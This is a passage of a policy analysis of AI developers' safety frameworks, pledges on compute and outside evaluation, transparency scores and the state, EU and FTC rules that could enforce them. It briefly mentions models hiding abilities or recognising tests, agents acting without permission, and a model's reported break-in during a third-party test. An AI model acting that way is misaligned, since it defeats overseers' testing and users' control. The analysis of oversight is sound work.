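Meta tested Muse Spark against its long-standing safety policies on violence, harm to children and criminal wrongdoing. These content policies suit a chatbot that might write something harmful, but an agent could send a polite email to the wrong person without breaking them.

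In its framework, Meta promises a "model spec", a public description of how its models should behave, including when they act as agents. The spec would cover honesty, following instructions and reasonable care, and Meta would publish tests of how well each model complied. This is the closest the framework comes to addressing everyday mistakes. If a Muse agent changed a password without permission, the owner could point to the passage it had violated. But the framework doesn't require a minimum level of compliance before deployment.

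The Muse Glimmer card is more specific. It lists policies on confirming irreversible actions, using no more data than necessary, staying within the limits of the agent's software and resisting prompt injection. Its privacy policy is based on contextual integrity, the theory that sharing information is appropriate if it fits the setting in which someone provided the information. By this standard, an agent selling its owner's car may give her address to the company collecting it, but not to everyone who asks about the price. These are policies for training a model, and the excerpted ratings beside them cover only the catastrophic risks.

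Meta also requires a risk review for every new launch, which must show that the risks are "sufficiently mitigated". This process probably mattered most for Muse. In principle, it could stop an agent that leaks photos. But the framework doesn't give the review's criteria, so the public can't tell what Meta counted as "sufficiently mitigated" when it launched the agent.

The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief on agent security is closer to the subject of the pledges than frameworks for models are. It makes the deployer responsible for building the controls around an agent, which partly explains why a framework for models leaves so much out. Meta takes the same view in its July report, recommending that outside programmers limit an agent's tools and isolate its workspace. The brief describes emerging practices but does not commit any company to delay an agent that lacks them.

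OpenAI has shown that a developer can measure everyday mistakes. According to its system card for Operator, a web-browsing agent released in January 2025, OpenAI ran an early version on 100 ordinary tasks without having the agent ask the user for confirmation. The agent made 13 errors, of which five were severe or hard to reverse, such as sending an email to the wrong person. With so few tasks, the true rate of serious errors could have been from about 2% to 11%. A Muse customer would still learn more about her own risk from this rough figure than from a rating for biological weapons.

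### The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Many developers concentrate on severe risks, as Meta does. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers, including Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Most of the policies describe thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which developers compare with test results to decide when a model needs stronger protection. All twelve have provisions on accountability and on updating the policy.

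The 2025 versions of Meta's main rivals' frameworks make a useful comparison, although companies have since changed or promised to change some of them.

| Framework | What should prevent a release | Outside evaluation | Threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, April 2026 | High or critical risk that safeguards have not reduced to moderate or lower | Where appropriate | AI does the research work of a senior engineer, or AI progress speeds up substantially |
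| Anthropic, 2025 | Safeguards below the standard required for the model's capabilities | Expert input, and a review of compliance about once a year | AI can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High capability without sufficient safeguards | Where OpenAI sees a need and suitable testers are available | AI helps each researcher as much as a skilled mid-career engineer would |
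| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A safety case that its governance body does not accept | At the company's discretion | AI substantially speeds up progress, or can do the work of any AI research team at Google |

Under all four frameworks, the developer may release a dangerous model if it judges that the safeguards are good enough. The frameworks therefore depend less on the threshold than on who judges the safeguards.

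OpenAI's 2025 framework also allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and publicly acknowledge its decision. Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its unconditional promise to pause. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules, so its 2025 framework is not a reliable indication of what it will do with its next model.

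Anthropic's 2025 policy had the strongest requirement for outside review, but the annual review examined whether Anthropic had followed its procedures. A company can follow every procedure and still misjudge a model, so this kind of review can't replace testing. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 could do more than any of these clauses require, if the companies give them enough freedom.

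The thresholds for automated research are harder to compare. An AI system could do everything a junior researcher does yet barely speed up research overall, because experiments still take time to run. AI tools could also double a laboratory's pace while people still chose every experiment. OpenAI's lower threshold would apply to useful assistants fairly early, while Google DeepMind's standard of replacing a whole team would apply much later. Two developers could therefore truthfully report different results for equally capable systems.

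### A capability threshold and a compute limit

Meta's framework treats automated research as a danger because new abilities could appear faster than the company can test for them. Meta suggests one sign that progress has sped up substantially: within an 18-month period, models reach the top of at least two recent benchmarks in each of several fields, each within six months of the benchmark's publication. A single unusual result wouldn't meet this definition, but the evidence could arrive well after the acceleration began.

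Zuckerberg's compute pledge would limit how many chips Meta uses for self-improvement, whereas the threshold concerns what AI systems can do with them. If AI agents could run a laboratory's entire research programme on 10% of its chips, the laboratory would have crossed the threshold but kept a promise to use most of its compute for serving people. If engineers used 70% of the chips for experiments with little help from AI, the threshold would not apply, but the laboratory would have broken the pledge on a broad reading.

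The threshold better matches Zuckerberg's fear of a system that gets a hundred times as much from each chip. But crossing it doesn't require Meta to do less research. Meta would assess the risk further, add safeguards and continue if it judged that they worked. Tests for the threshold may also fail if a model recognises them or hides its ability, while an auditor can count chips without relying on the model's behaviour.

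A developer could combine a compute limit with a capability threshold, for example by limiting self-improvement to 25% of its chips now and to 5% once a model could do a senior engineer's research. This would tighten the limit when each chip became more powerful. Meta's framework has no such rule. In that framework, compute mainly determines which models are covered (one criterion is at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training) and when a new report is due. The September pledge therefore remains outside the framework.

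### What each developer has promised

| Developer | What it held back in 2026 | Outside evaluation | Limit on self-improvement compute | Safety documents on agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse, for several months | Says it already uses evaluators "in several areas" | A "significant majority" for serving people | Model reports and a description of Muse's design |
| OpenAI | Training runs and GPT-6.1 Astra | Promised embedded evaluators | None known; proposes limits on capability | System card for Operator in 2025; unclear for Dots |
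| Anthropic | Higher-risk training, and later its next model | Has begun working with embedded evaluators | None known; has published its own split | Reports on its models |
| Google | None known | Its AI chief backed Amodei's proposal | None known | Reports on its models |

Only Meta promises to limit the compute used for self-improvement, but its promise on outside evaluation is weaker than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A company can do well on every pledge in the table even if its agent leaks addresses, because none of them sets a limit on such failures.

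The documents on agents are the hardest to compare. OpenAI's card for Operator is more than a year older than Dots, and its results may not apply to Dots, which has a new model and different permissions. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published an equivalent card for Dots. The most useful document for a buyer choosing between Muse and Dots would cover the agent as sold, with its memory, its usual permissions and its safeguards switched on.

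Start-ups complicate the comparison further. A company such as Instinct could build an agent on another developer's model and have no frontier safety framework of its own. The developer may have tested the model thoroughly, but it doesn't control the permissions the start-up gives the agent. Similarly, early versions of Meta's agent, Muse, ran on Anthropic's models, but Anthropic's framework could not have determined when Muse should ask before changing a password.

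### The board's power over releases

In August, Zuckerberg promised Meta's board power over release criteria, which would be a stronger check on the company's executives than anything in Version 2. reporter.gr's *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάγκερμπεγκ* reports that he also urged other companies to adopt similar structures and wanted a version of the process for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Ο Zuckerberg προειδοποιεί κατά της συγκέντρωσης ισχύος στην εποχή της AI* (2026) described the mechanism as planned, so it may not have been in place when he wrote.

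Under Version 2, the board oversees product and regulatory compliance only in general, while Wang and the director make decisions about individual models. Giving the board the power to reject a model would be a real change, because board members don't run the laboratory and have less reason than its managers to defend a launch date.

The arrangement concerns new models, though, so it may not cover every product. Muse, for example, went on sale months after Meta had released Muse Spark. If Meta builds another agent on a model the board has already approved, the directors might have no say over it, even if the agent has new powers over its owner's accounts. They could close this gap by making their approval depend on how Meta intends to use the model.

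The more basic objection is that Zuckerberg controls the election of the directors. Most of his shares carry ten votes each, while ordinary shares carry one. If a founder owned 14 of a company's 100 shares, and his carried ten votes each while the other 86 carried one, he would have 140 of the 226 votes, or about 62%. Zuckerberg's position is close to this, so other shareholders can't elect a director he opposes or keep one he wants to replace.

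Independent directors still have some power. They owe legal duties to the company and all its shareholders, and a resignation over an unsafe model would be embarrassing and hard to hide. Removing a director who had just rejected a release would also hurt Zuckerberg. But he would rarely need to do so if he could choose directors who shared his view of acceptable risk. Stock-exchange rules on independence concern a director's ties to the company, and they let a controlling shareholder choose the director.

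Directors also need information from people other than those seeking approval. If Wang's staff run the tests, write the risk assessment and present it to the board, the directors may have little basis for disagreeing. Giving directors the right to commission their own evaluators, and to hear from them without Meta's executives in the room, would help even if Zuckerberg kept his voting control.

It is unclear whether Meta has published the criteria the board is supposed to approve. Version 2 contains several numerical examples, including the limits for BioTIER and Agentic Misalignment, but it predates Zuckerberg's announcement by four months. Wang and the director must confirm its updates, and it does not mention a board vote. The new framework that Meta cited for Muse Wonder may contain the board's criteria, but Meta did not mention a board decision when it announced the model. To check the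 promise, outsiders would need the criteria, the date the board approved them, and a record of whether the board voted on Muse Wonder before its release.

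## How outsiders track promises and when the law can enforce them

Outsiders checking whether a developer has kept a promise usually have to start with what it publishes. Several research groups systematically score companies based on these documents. Regulators and courts can also demand unpublished documents, but only where a law gives them grounds to do so.

### Five ways to keep score

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much companies disclose about their main models, from the training data to how people use the finished product. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' safety practices more broadly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what developers had made public about 30 agent products.

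Two other exercises deal directly with promises. In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that the companies had kept them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. METR's comparison of the published frameworks is the nearest thing to a compliance check on that promise.

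| Exercise | Sample | Rubric | Result | Evidence up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies | 100 yes-or-no questions on disclosure | Average 41 out of 100; IBM 95, xAI and Midjourney 14 | 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies | 37 indicators, graded by seven experts | Anthropic C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind C, Meta D+; three companies failed | June 2026 |
| Staufer and colleagues | 30 agents | 45 items of information each, eight of them on safety | Nothing public for 135 of 240 safety items | December 2025 |
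| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies | 30 yes-or-no tests drawn from the commitments | Average 53%; OpenAI 83%, Apple 13% | December 2024 |
| METR | 20 companies that signed in Seoul | Whether a framework exists, and what it contains | 12 frameworks, eight with conditions for halting development | December 2025 |

All this evidence dates from before Muse went on sale, so none of the scores covers it. The agent index is the most relevant source. It found no information on outside testing for 23 of the 30 agents, and only four had a system card, meaning a safety report on the agent as well as the model inside it. Muse would probably do better than most on isolation and bug bounties, because Meta has described both in public, but on outside testing before launch it would be much like the 23 agents with no information.

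Staufer and colleagues also found that 21 of the agents had no documented practice of telling people that they were dealing with an AI. Someone haggling over a used car might never learn that they were negotiating with the seller's agent. Only one agent, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, cryptographically signed its requests to websites. Without a signature, it is harder to prove what an agent did, which would matter in any lawsuit about it.

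### What a score says about conduct

A score of zero often means only that a company has disclosed nothing. Wang and colleagues gave 11 of the 16 companies they scored, including Meta, a zero for protecting model weights from theft. But only one of the eight White House commitments was about public reporting, so a company could have guarded its weights well and still scored zero. When Wan and colleagues later asked a similar question, 8 of their 13 companies described their protections, some for the first time, but Meta again did not.

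A company can also earn points by admitting to something bad. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives the item-by-item scores behind the transparency index for Llama 4, the model family that preceded Muse Spark. One item covers which outsiders evaluated the model before release and on what terms. Meta disclosed nothing about this and got no point. Under the rubric, it would have earned the point by stating that no outsider had evaluated the model. That makes sense in an index of transparency, but a reader who took the score as a measure of safety would be counting the lack of outside evaluation in the company's favor.

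The scoring rules can be harsh, too. Meta disclosed that pre-training Llama 4 took 7.38 million GPU-hours, but scored zero because the rubric requires the number of arithmetic operations, which anyone who knows the chips could roughly estimate from the GPU-hours. IBM, Writer and DeepSeek gave information on how they divide computing capacity among their teams, the item closest to Zuckerberg's compute promise, but Meta gave none. The scorers can check that such figures exist, but can hardly check whether they are right. The rubric's sample answer lists four shares that add up to 95%.

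A company's effort also affects its score. Companies could reply to their first marks, and their replies raised the final scores by almost ten points on average. Meta prepared its own submission in 2025, so a lack of effort probably doesn't explain why its score fell by 29 points, to about half its 2024 level. A harder test is part of the explanation, since Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 questions and left nine unchanged, but Amazon lost only two points on the same test.

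The Future of Life Institute lets its seven reviewers choose their own weights and keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether Meta's D+ reflects broad agreement or an average of opposite views. The institute also campaigns on AI policy, and its indicators include whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's own survey. A careful company would therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

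Expert graders, however, can consider conduct that a checklist would miss. The institute found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. An employee deciding whether to report a problem with Muse would probably give more weight to that enforcement than to the policy.

Repeated scoring is most useful for catching withdrawn promises, because anyone can compare the old text with the new. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger limit. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it.

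Simple counts can miss that kind of change. METR lists Meta among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, because Meta's 2025 framework said it would stop work on a model whose critical risk it could not reduce. Meta has since softened that wording, but a count of clauses might well still include it. The count also makes the signatories as a group look better than they should, since only 12 of the 20 (60%) produced a framework, and the promise required little more than publishing one.

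The White House commitments had a more basic flaw, since they applied only to models more powerful than those already available and nobody set up a way to monitor them. Wang and colleagues can tell whether a company published evidence that it did something, but not whether it would have done so without the promise. They recommend that future commitments name a specific goal, define the evidence that would show the company had met it, and suit the company's place in the industry. They also suggest a public progress report after six months. Zuckerberg's compute promise meets none of these recommendations.

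### The instruments and their reach

A score can embarrass a company but can't force it to hand over documents. Eight legal or political instruments might force disclosure, or at least punish a false statement.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | What it asks for | From | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on those with revenue above $500 million | A published framework that the developer follows; reports on new models and serious incidents | January 2026 | State attorney general |
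| California SB 813 (bill) | Developers that volunteer | Certification, in return for some protection in lawsuits | No settled date | Private bodies approved by the state |
| California AB 1405 (bill) | AI auditors | Registration with the state | Proposed for 2027 | A state agency |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Published safety protocols; incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 | A new state office and the attorney general |
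| Illinois SB 315 | AI developers | Audits | 2028, for the audits | Auditors |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Documentation; for the most powerful models, also testing, risk reduction and incident reports | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office |
| U.S. consumer-protection law | Nearly every company that sells to consumers | No deceptive claims | Long in force | Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general |
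| White House Accord | Six companies, including Meta | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | September 2026 | The auditor, with no legal penalty |

### How California makes a framework binding

SB 53 matters for promises mainly because it requires large frontier developers not only to write and publish a safety framework but also, in the text that METR quotes, to "implement" and "comply with" it. A company that ignored its own framework in 2025 broke a promise, but doing so now may also break the law.

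SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the same figure Meta uses in its framework. A large developer that releases a new frontier model must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with their own frameworks, but it excuses statements made in good faith and with good reason.

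The law's definition of "catastrophic" excludes most of what can go wrong with a personal agent. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A leak of a family's photos would not qualify. Meta may not even have had to report the break-in by Muse Spark 1.1 during Irregular's test, because the statute's category for loss of control requires that somebody was hurt.

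SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework at any time, provided that it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. So the law could be enforced against a company that quietly broke a promise, but not against one that publicly withdrew the promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta took in that much from advertising in a little over two minutes, on average. In the earlier two-developer example, a fine of this size would add almost nothing to L, the cost of releasing something unsafe. A lawsuit by the state could still hurt Meta by bringing internal documents into court and giving private plaintiffs material to quote.

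Nobody routinely inspects developers under SB 53, so the attorney general depends on developers' own reports, employees (whom the law protects if they report serious dangers), and outsiders who read the documents closely. Fortune reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework called for. OpenAI said it had complied. The dispute turned partly on ambiguous wording in OpenAI's own framework. No court is known to have decided what "comply with" requires.

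SB 813 and AB 1405 were attempts to supply the missing inspectors. As proposed in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, who would gain some protection from lawsuits in return. These specialists could update their standards faster than a legislature can, but developers might choose the least demanding certifier, while certification would make it harder for victims to sue. AB 1405 was narrower. It would have required AI auditors to register and given the public a way to report auditor misconduct. It is unclear whether either bill became law before the two-year session ended in 2026, so both are best treated as proposals.

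### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but will give large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident after establishing that one has occurred, while California usually allows 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Staff who specialize in these reports might notice a weak one sooner than an attorney general with many other responsibilities would. But the act's main duties start only in January 2027, so nobody can yet judge how well the office works.

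Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits starting in 2028. These could be more useful to outsiders than another published framework, because an auditor can compare the framework with internal records. Their usefulness will depend on whether auditors also test the systems or only check that the company followed its procedures, as the annual reviewers do under Anthropic's 2025 policy.

The federal government may also challenge state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest them in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a court could strike one down, and Congress could override them all.

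The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The provider must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, appoint experts to evaluate a model and order a company to withdraw it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, 3% would be about $7 billion if its annual revenue were four times its advertising revenue in that second quarter.

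Most leading developers have signed a code of practice that spells out how to comply with the Act. METR quotes the code's requirement that signatories define "measurable" tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. This would help with the common complaint that the thresholds in safety frameworks are too vague to test. Meta refused to sign when the code came out in July 2025. It still has to obey the Act, but can try to show compliance in its own way.

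The Act applies only to models offered in the EU, and Meta launched Muse in the United States. Its rules for general-purpose models mainly address severe risks. Separate rules cover high-risk uses, such as hiring, but amendments in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported. No developer is known to have been fined under the rules for general-purpose models.

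### Deceptive claims and the Federal Trade Commission

Consumer-protection law is older and much less specific, so it better fits statements like Zuckerberg's. Under federal law, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The harm doesn't have to be catastrophic, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't need to prove that the company meant to deceive.

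The FTC has used this law against exaggerated claims about AI. It alleged that DoNotPay, which sold what it called a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 to settle the case. Because the case was settled and concerned what a product could do, it does not establish how a court would treat a chief executive's account of why a product was late.

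A lawsuit against Nike is a closer parallel. Nike had publicly defended the working conditions in its suppliers' factories, and a Californian sued it for misleading consumers. In 2002 the California Supreme Court held that such statements could count as commercial speech, which is subject to consumer law, even though they were about the company's conduct and part of a public debate. The two sides settled before a trial, and other courts may rule differently. Meta would surely argue that a post about the pace of AI development is political speech. A customer who subscribed to Muse because she had read that Meta delayed it for safety might argue that the post is commercial speech.

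For a first offence, the FTC usually obtains an order forbidding the conduct, and large fines follow only if the company breaks the order. For example, Facebook (now Meta) accepted a privacy order in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating that order. The 2019 settlement forbade false claims about the privacy and security of users' information, and required an independent assessor and a privacy committee of independent directors.

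This order may apply to Muse more easily than any of the new AI laws, because an agent that reads its owner's email and photos handles the kind of information the order protects. If Meta claimed that people decide how much access Muse gets, and the agent then read messages without permission, the FTC could ask whether the claim was false. It would need the logs to find out, and Meta disputes the public complaint of this kind. An order also does not guarantee compliance. In 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had not fully complied with this one either, which Meta denied.

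The FTC is also conducting an industry-wide investigation of AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun weeks earlier, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. An inquiry is not a finding of wrongdoing, and no resulting case is publicly known. Its main value for now is that the FTC can compel companies to produce internal documents before it sues anyone, which researchers who score published reports cannot do.

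### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord, which resembles Meta's privacy settlement but can't be enforced in court. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. In October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported, but the Accord contains no fines for Clayton to impose.

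The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments by naming someone to check whether the promises are kept. As with any outside evaluator, whether this helps the public depends on what the auditor can see and what gets published. It also depends on who chooses the auditor. The committee has the same weakness as any other committee of Meta's board, because Zuckerberg controls who sits on the board.

The agreement could gain some legal force indirectly. For years American companies could join voluntary programmes in which they promised to protect Europeans' data, and the FTC brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part. If Meta advertised that an independent auditor had approved Muse under the Accord when no auditor had looked at it, the FTC could likewise treat the advertisement as deceptive. A company that signed and then said nothing more would be harder to pursue.

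### The three pledges in front of a judge

The legal position differs a good deal between the pledges.

| Suppose that | Consumer-protection law | AI statutes | White House Accord | Tested in a case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Muse delay was not for safety | Possible, if the claim influenced buyers | Unlikely, because the reported faults were not catastrophic | No penalty | Product claims, yes; reasons for a delay, no |
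| No real evaluator existed | The strongest case, since the claim would be plainly false | Possible under SB 53, if a model report misstated outsiders' role; the EU could run its own tests | The auditor might object, without legal effect | False claims of outside approval, yes; AI evaluators, no |
| Most compute went to self-improvement | Weak, because the promise has no number and buyers may not care | No limit on compute, unless Meta put one in its framework | No known limit on compute | No |

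Zuckerberg's explanation for the delay would be hard to challenge even with Meta's internal messages. Employees' tests had found real faults, and Meta did further security work before the launch. If the company also wanted to stop Muse from losing track of ticket websites, Zuckerberg mentioned the more flattering of two reasons. A court might call that misleading if safety was a minor reason, but probably not if it was one of several serious ones.

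A claim about evaluators is easier to prove or disprove because there is a named evaluator, a contract and a report to check. The published record supports Zuckerberg's statement that Meta uses outsiders "in several areas". Meta would run a greater risk if it said independent experts had tested Muse without adding that they had tested only the model.

Besides the percentage in the compute promise, a lawyer could examine whether Meta ever adopted the policy. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta "has made this commitment", so if nobody at Meta had adopted such a policy, the statement would be false however the company used its chips. A promise about the future can also be deceptive if the person making it does not intend to keep it, although intentions are difficult to prove. Investors might be better placed to sue than Muse's customers, since how Meta divides its compute affects tens of billions of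 dollars of spending. But "significant majority" is vague, and American courts often dismiss investors' claims that are based on vague, optimistic statements.

Meta could make the promise much easier to enforce by adding it to its safety framework as a protection against losing control of AI. SB 53 would then require Meta to keep the promise for as long as it stayed in the framework. Meta has not announced any plan to add it.

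### Whether legal risk makes promises vaguer

A company that expects lawsuits over its promises has a reason to make fewer or vaguer ones. Suppose a developer expects to spend between 60% and 80% of its compute on users, depending on the month. If it promises 75%, anyone with the figures can prove that it broke its word in some months, so it is safer to promise a "significant majority", which it can meet every month. OpenAI's 20% promise to its Superalignment team became an embarrassment largely because it contained a number. A law that punishes broken promises but doesn't require any could therefore leave the public with statements too vague to check.

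Recent events fit this objection. SB 53 began binding large developers to their frameworks in January 2026. In February, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause, and in April, Meta softened its wording. The Future of Life Institute notes that several companies revised their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But the same revisions made the frameworks fuller, and Anthropic gave competition as its reason, so the timing is only weak evidence that lawyers prompted the changes.

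A legislature can require companies to disclose the facts themselves, whatever they have promised. If every large developer had to publish how it divided its compute, Meta could not protect itself with a vague phrase, because readers would see the percentage. The same rule could cover the names of outside evaluators, their terms of work, and the number of serious incidents per million tasks. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclose most about subjects that the law or ordinary business practice already obliges them to cover, such as terms of use, and much less about compute and how people use their models.

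If a developer had to disclose how it divides its compute, rivals could learn how much it was committing to its next model. IBM has shown that a company can publish nearly everything about a model, but it put that model's total cost at about $10 million, so it had far less to give away than Meta does. SB 53 sensibly lets developers redact trade secrets and security details, but they could also use this to hide an awkward figure. Disclosure rules would also have to set the units and define what counts as serving people.

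American courts may also object to some kinds of compulsory disclosure. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social network X against a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court thought the law probably forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A rule requiring Meta to report how many GPU-hours it had used for each purpose would be more likely to survive a challenge in court than one requiring it to explain its views on recursive self-improvement.
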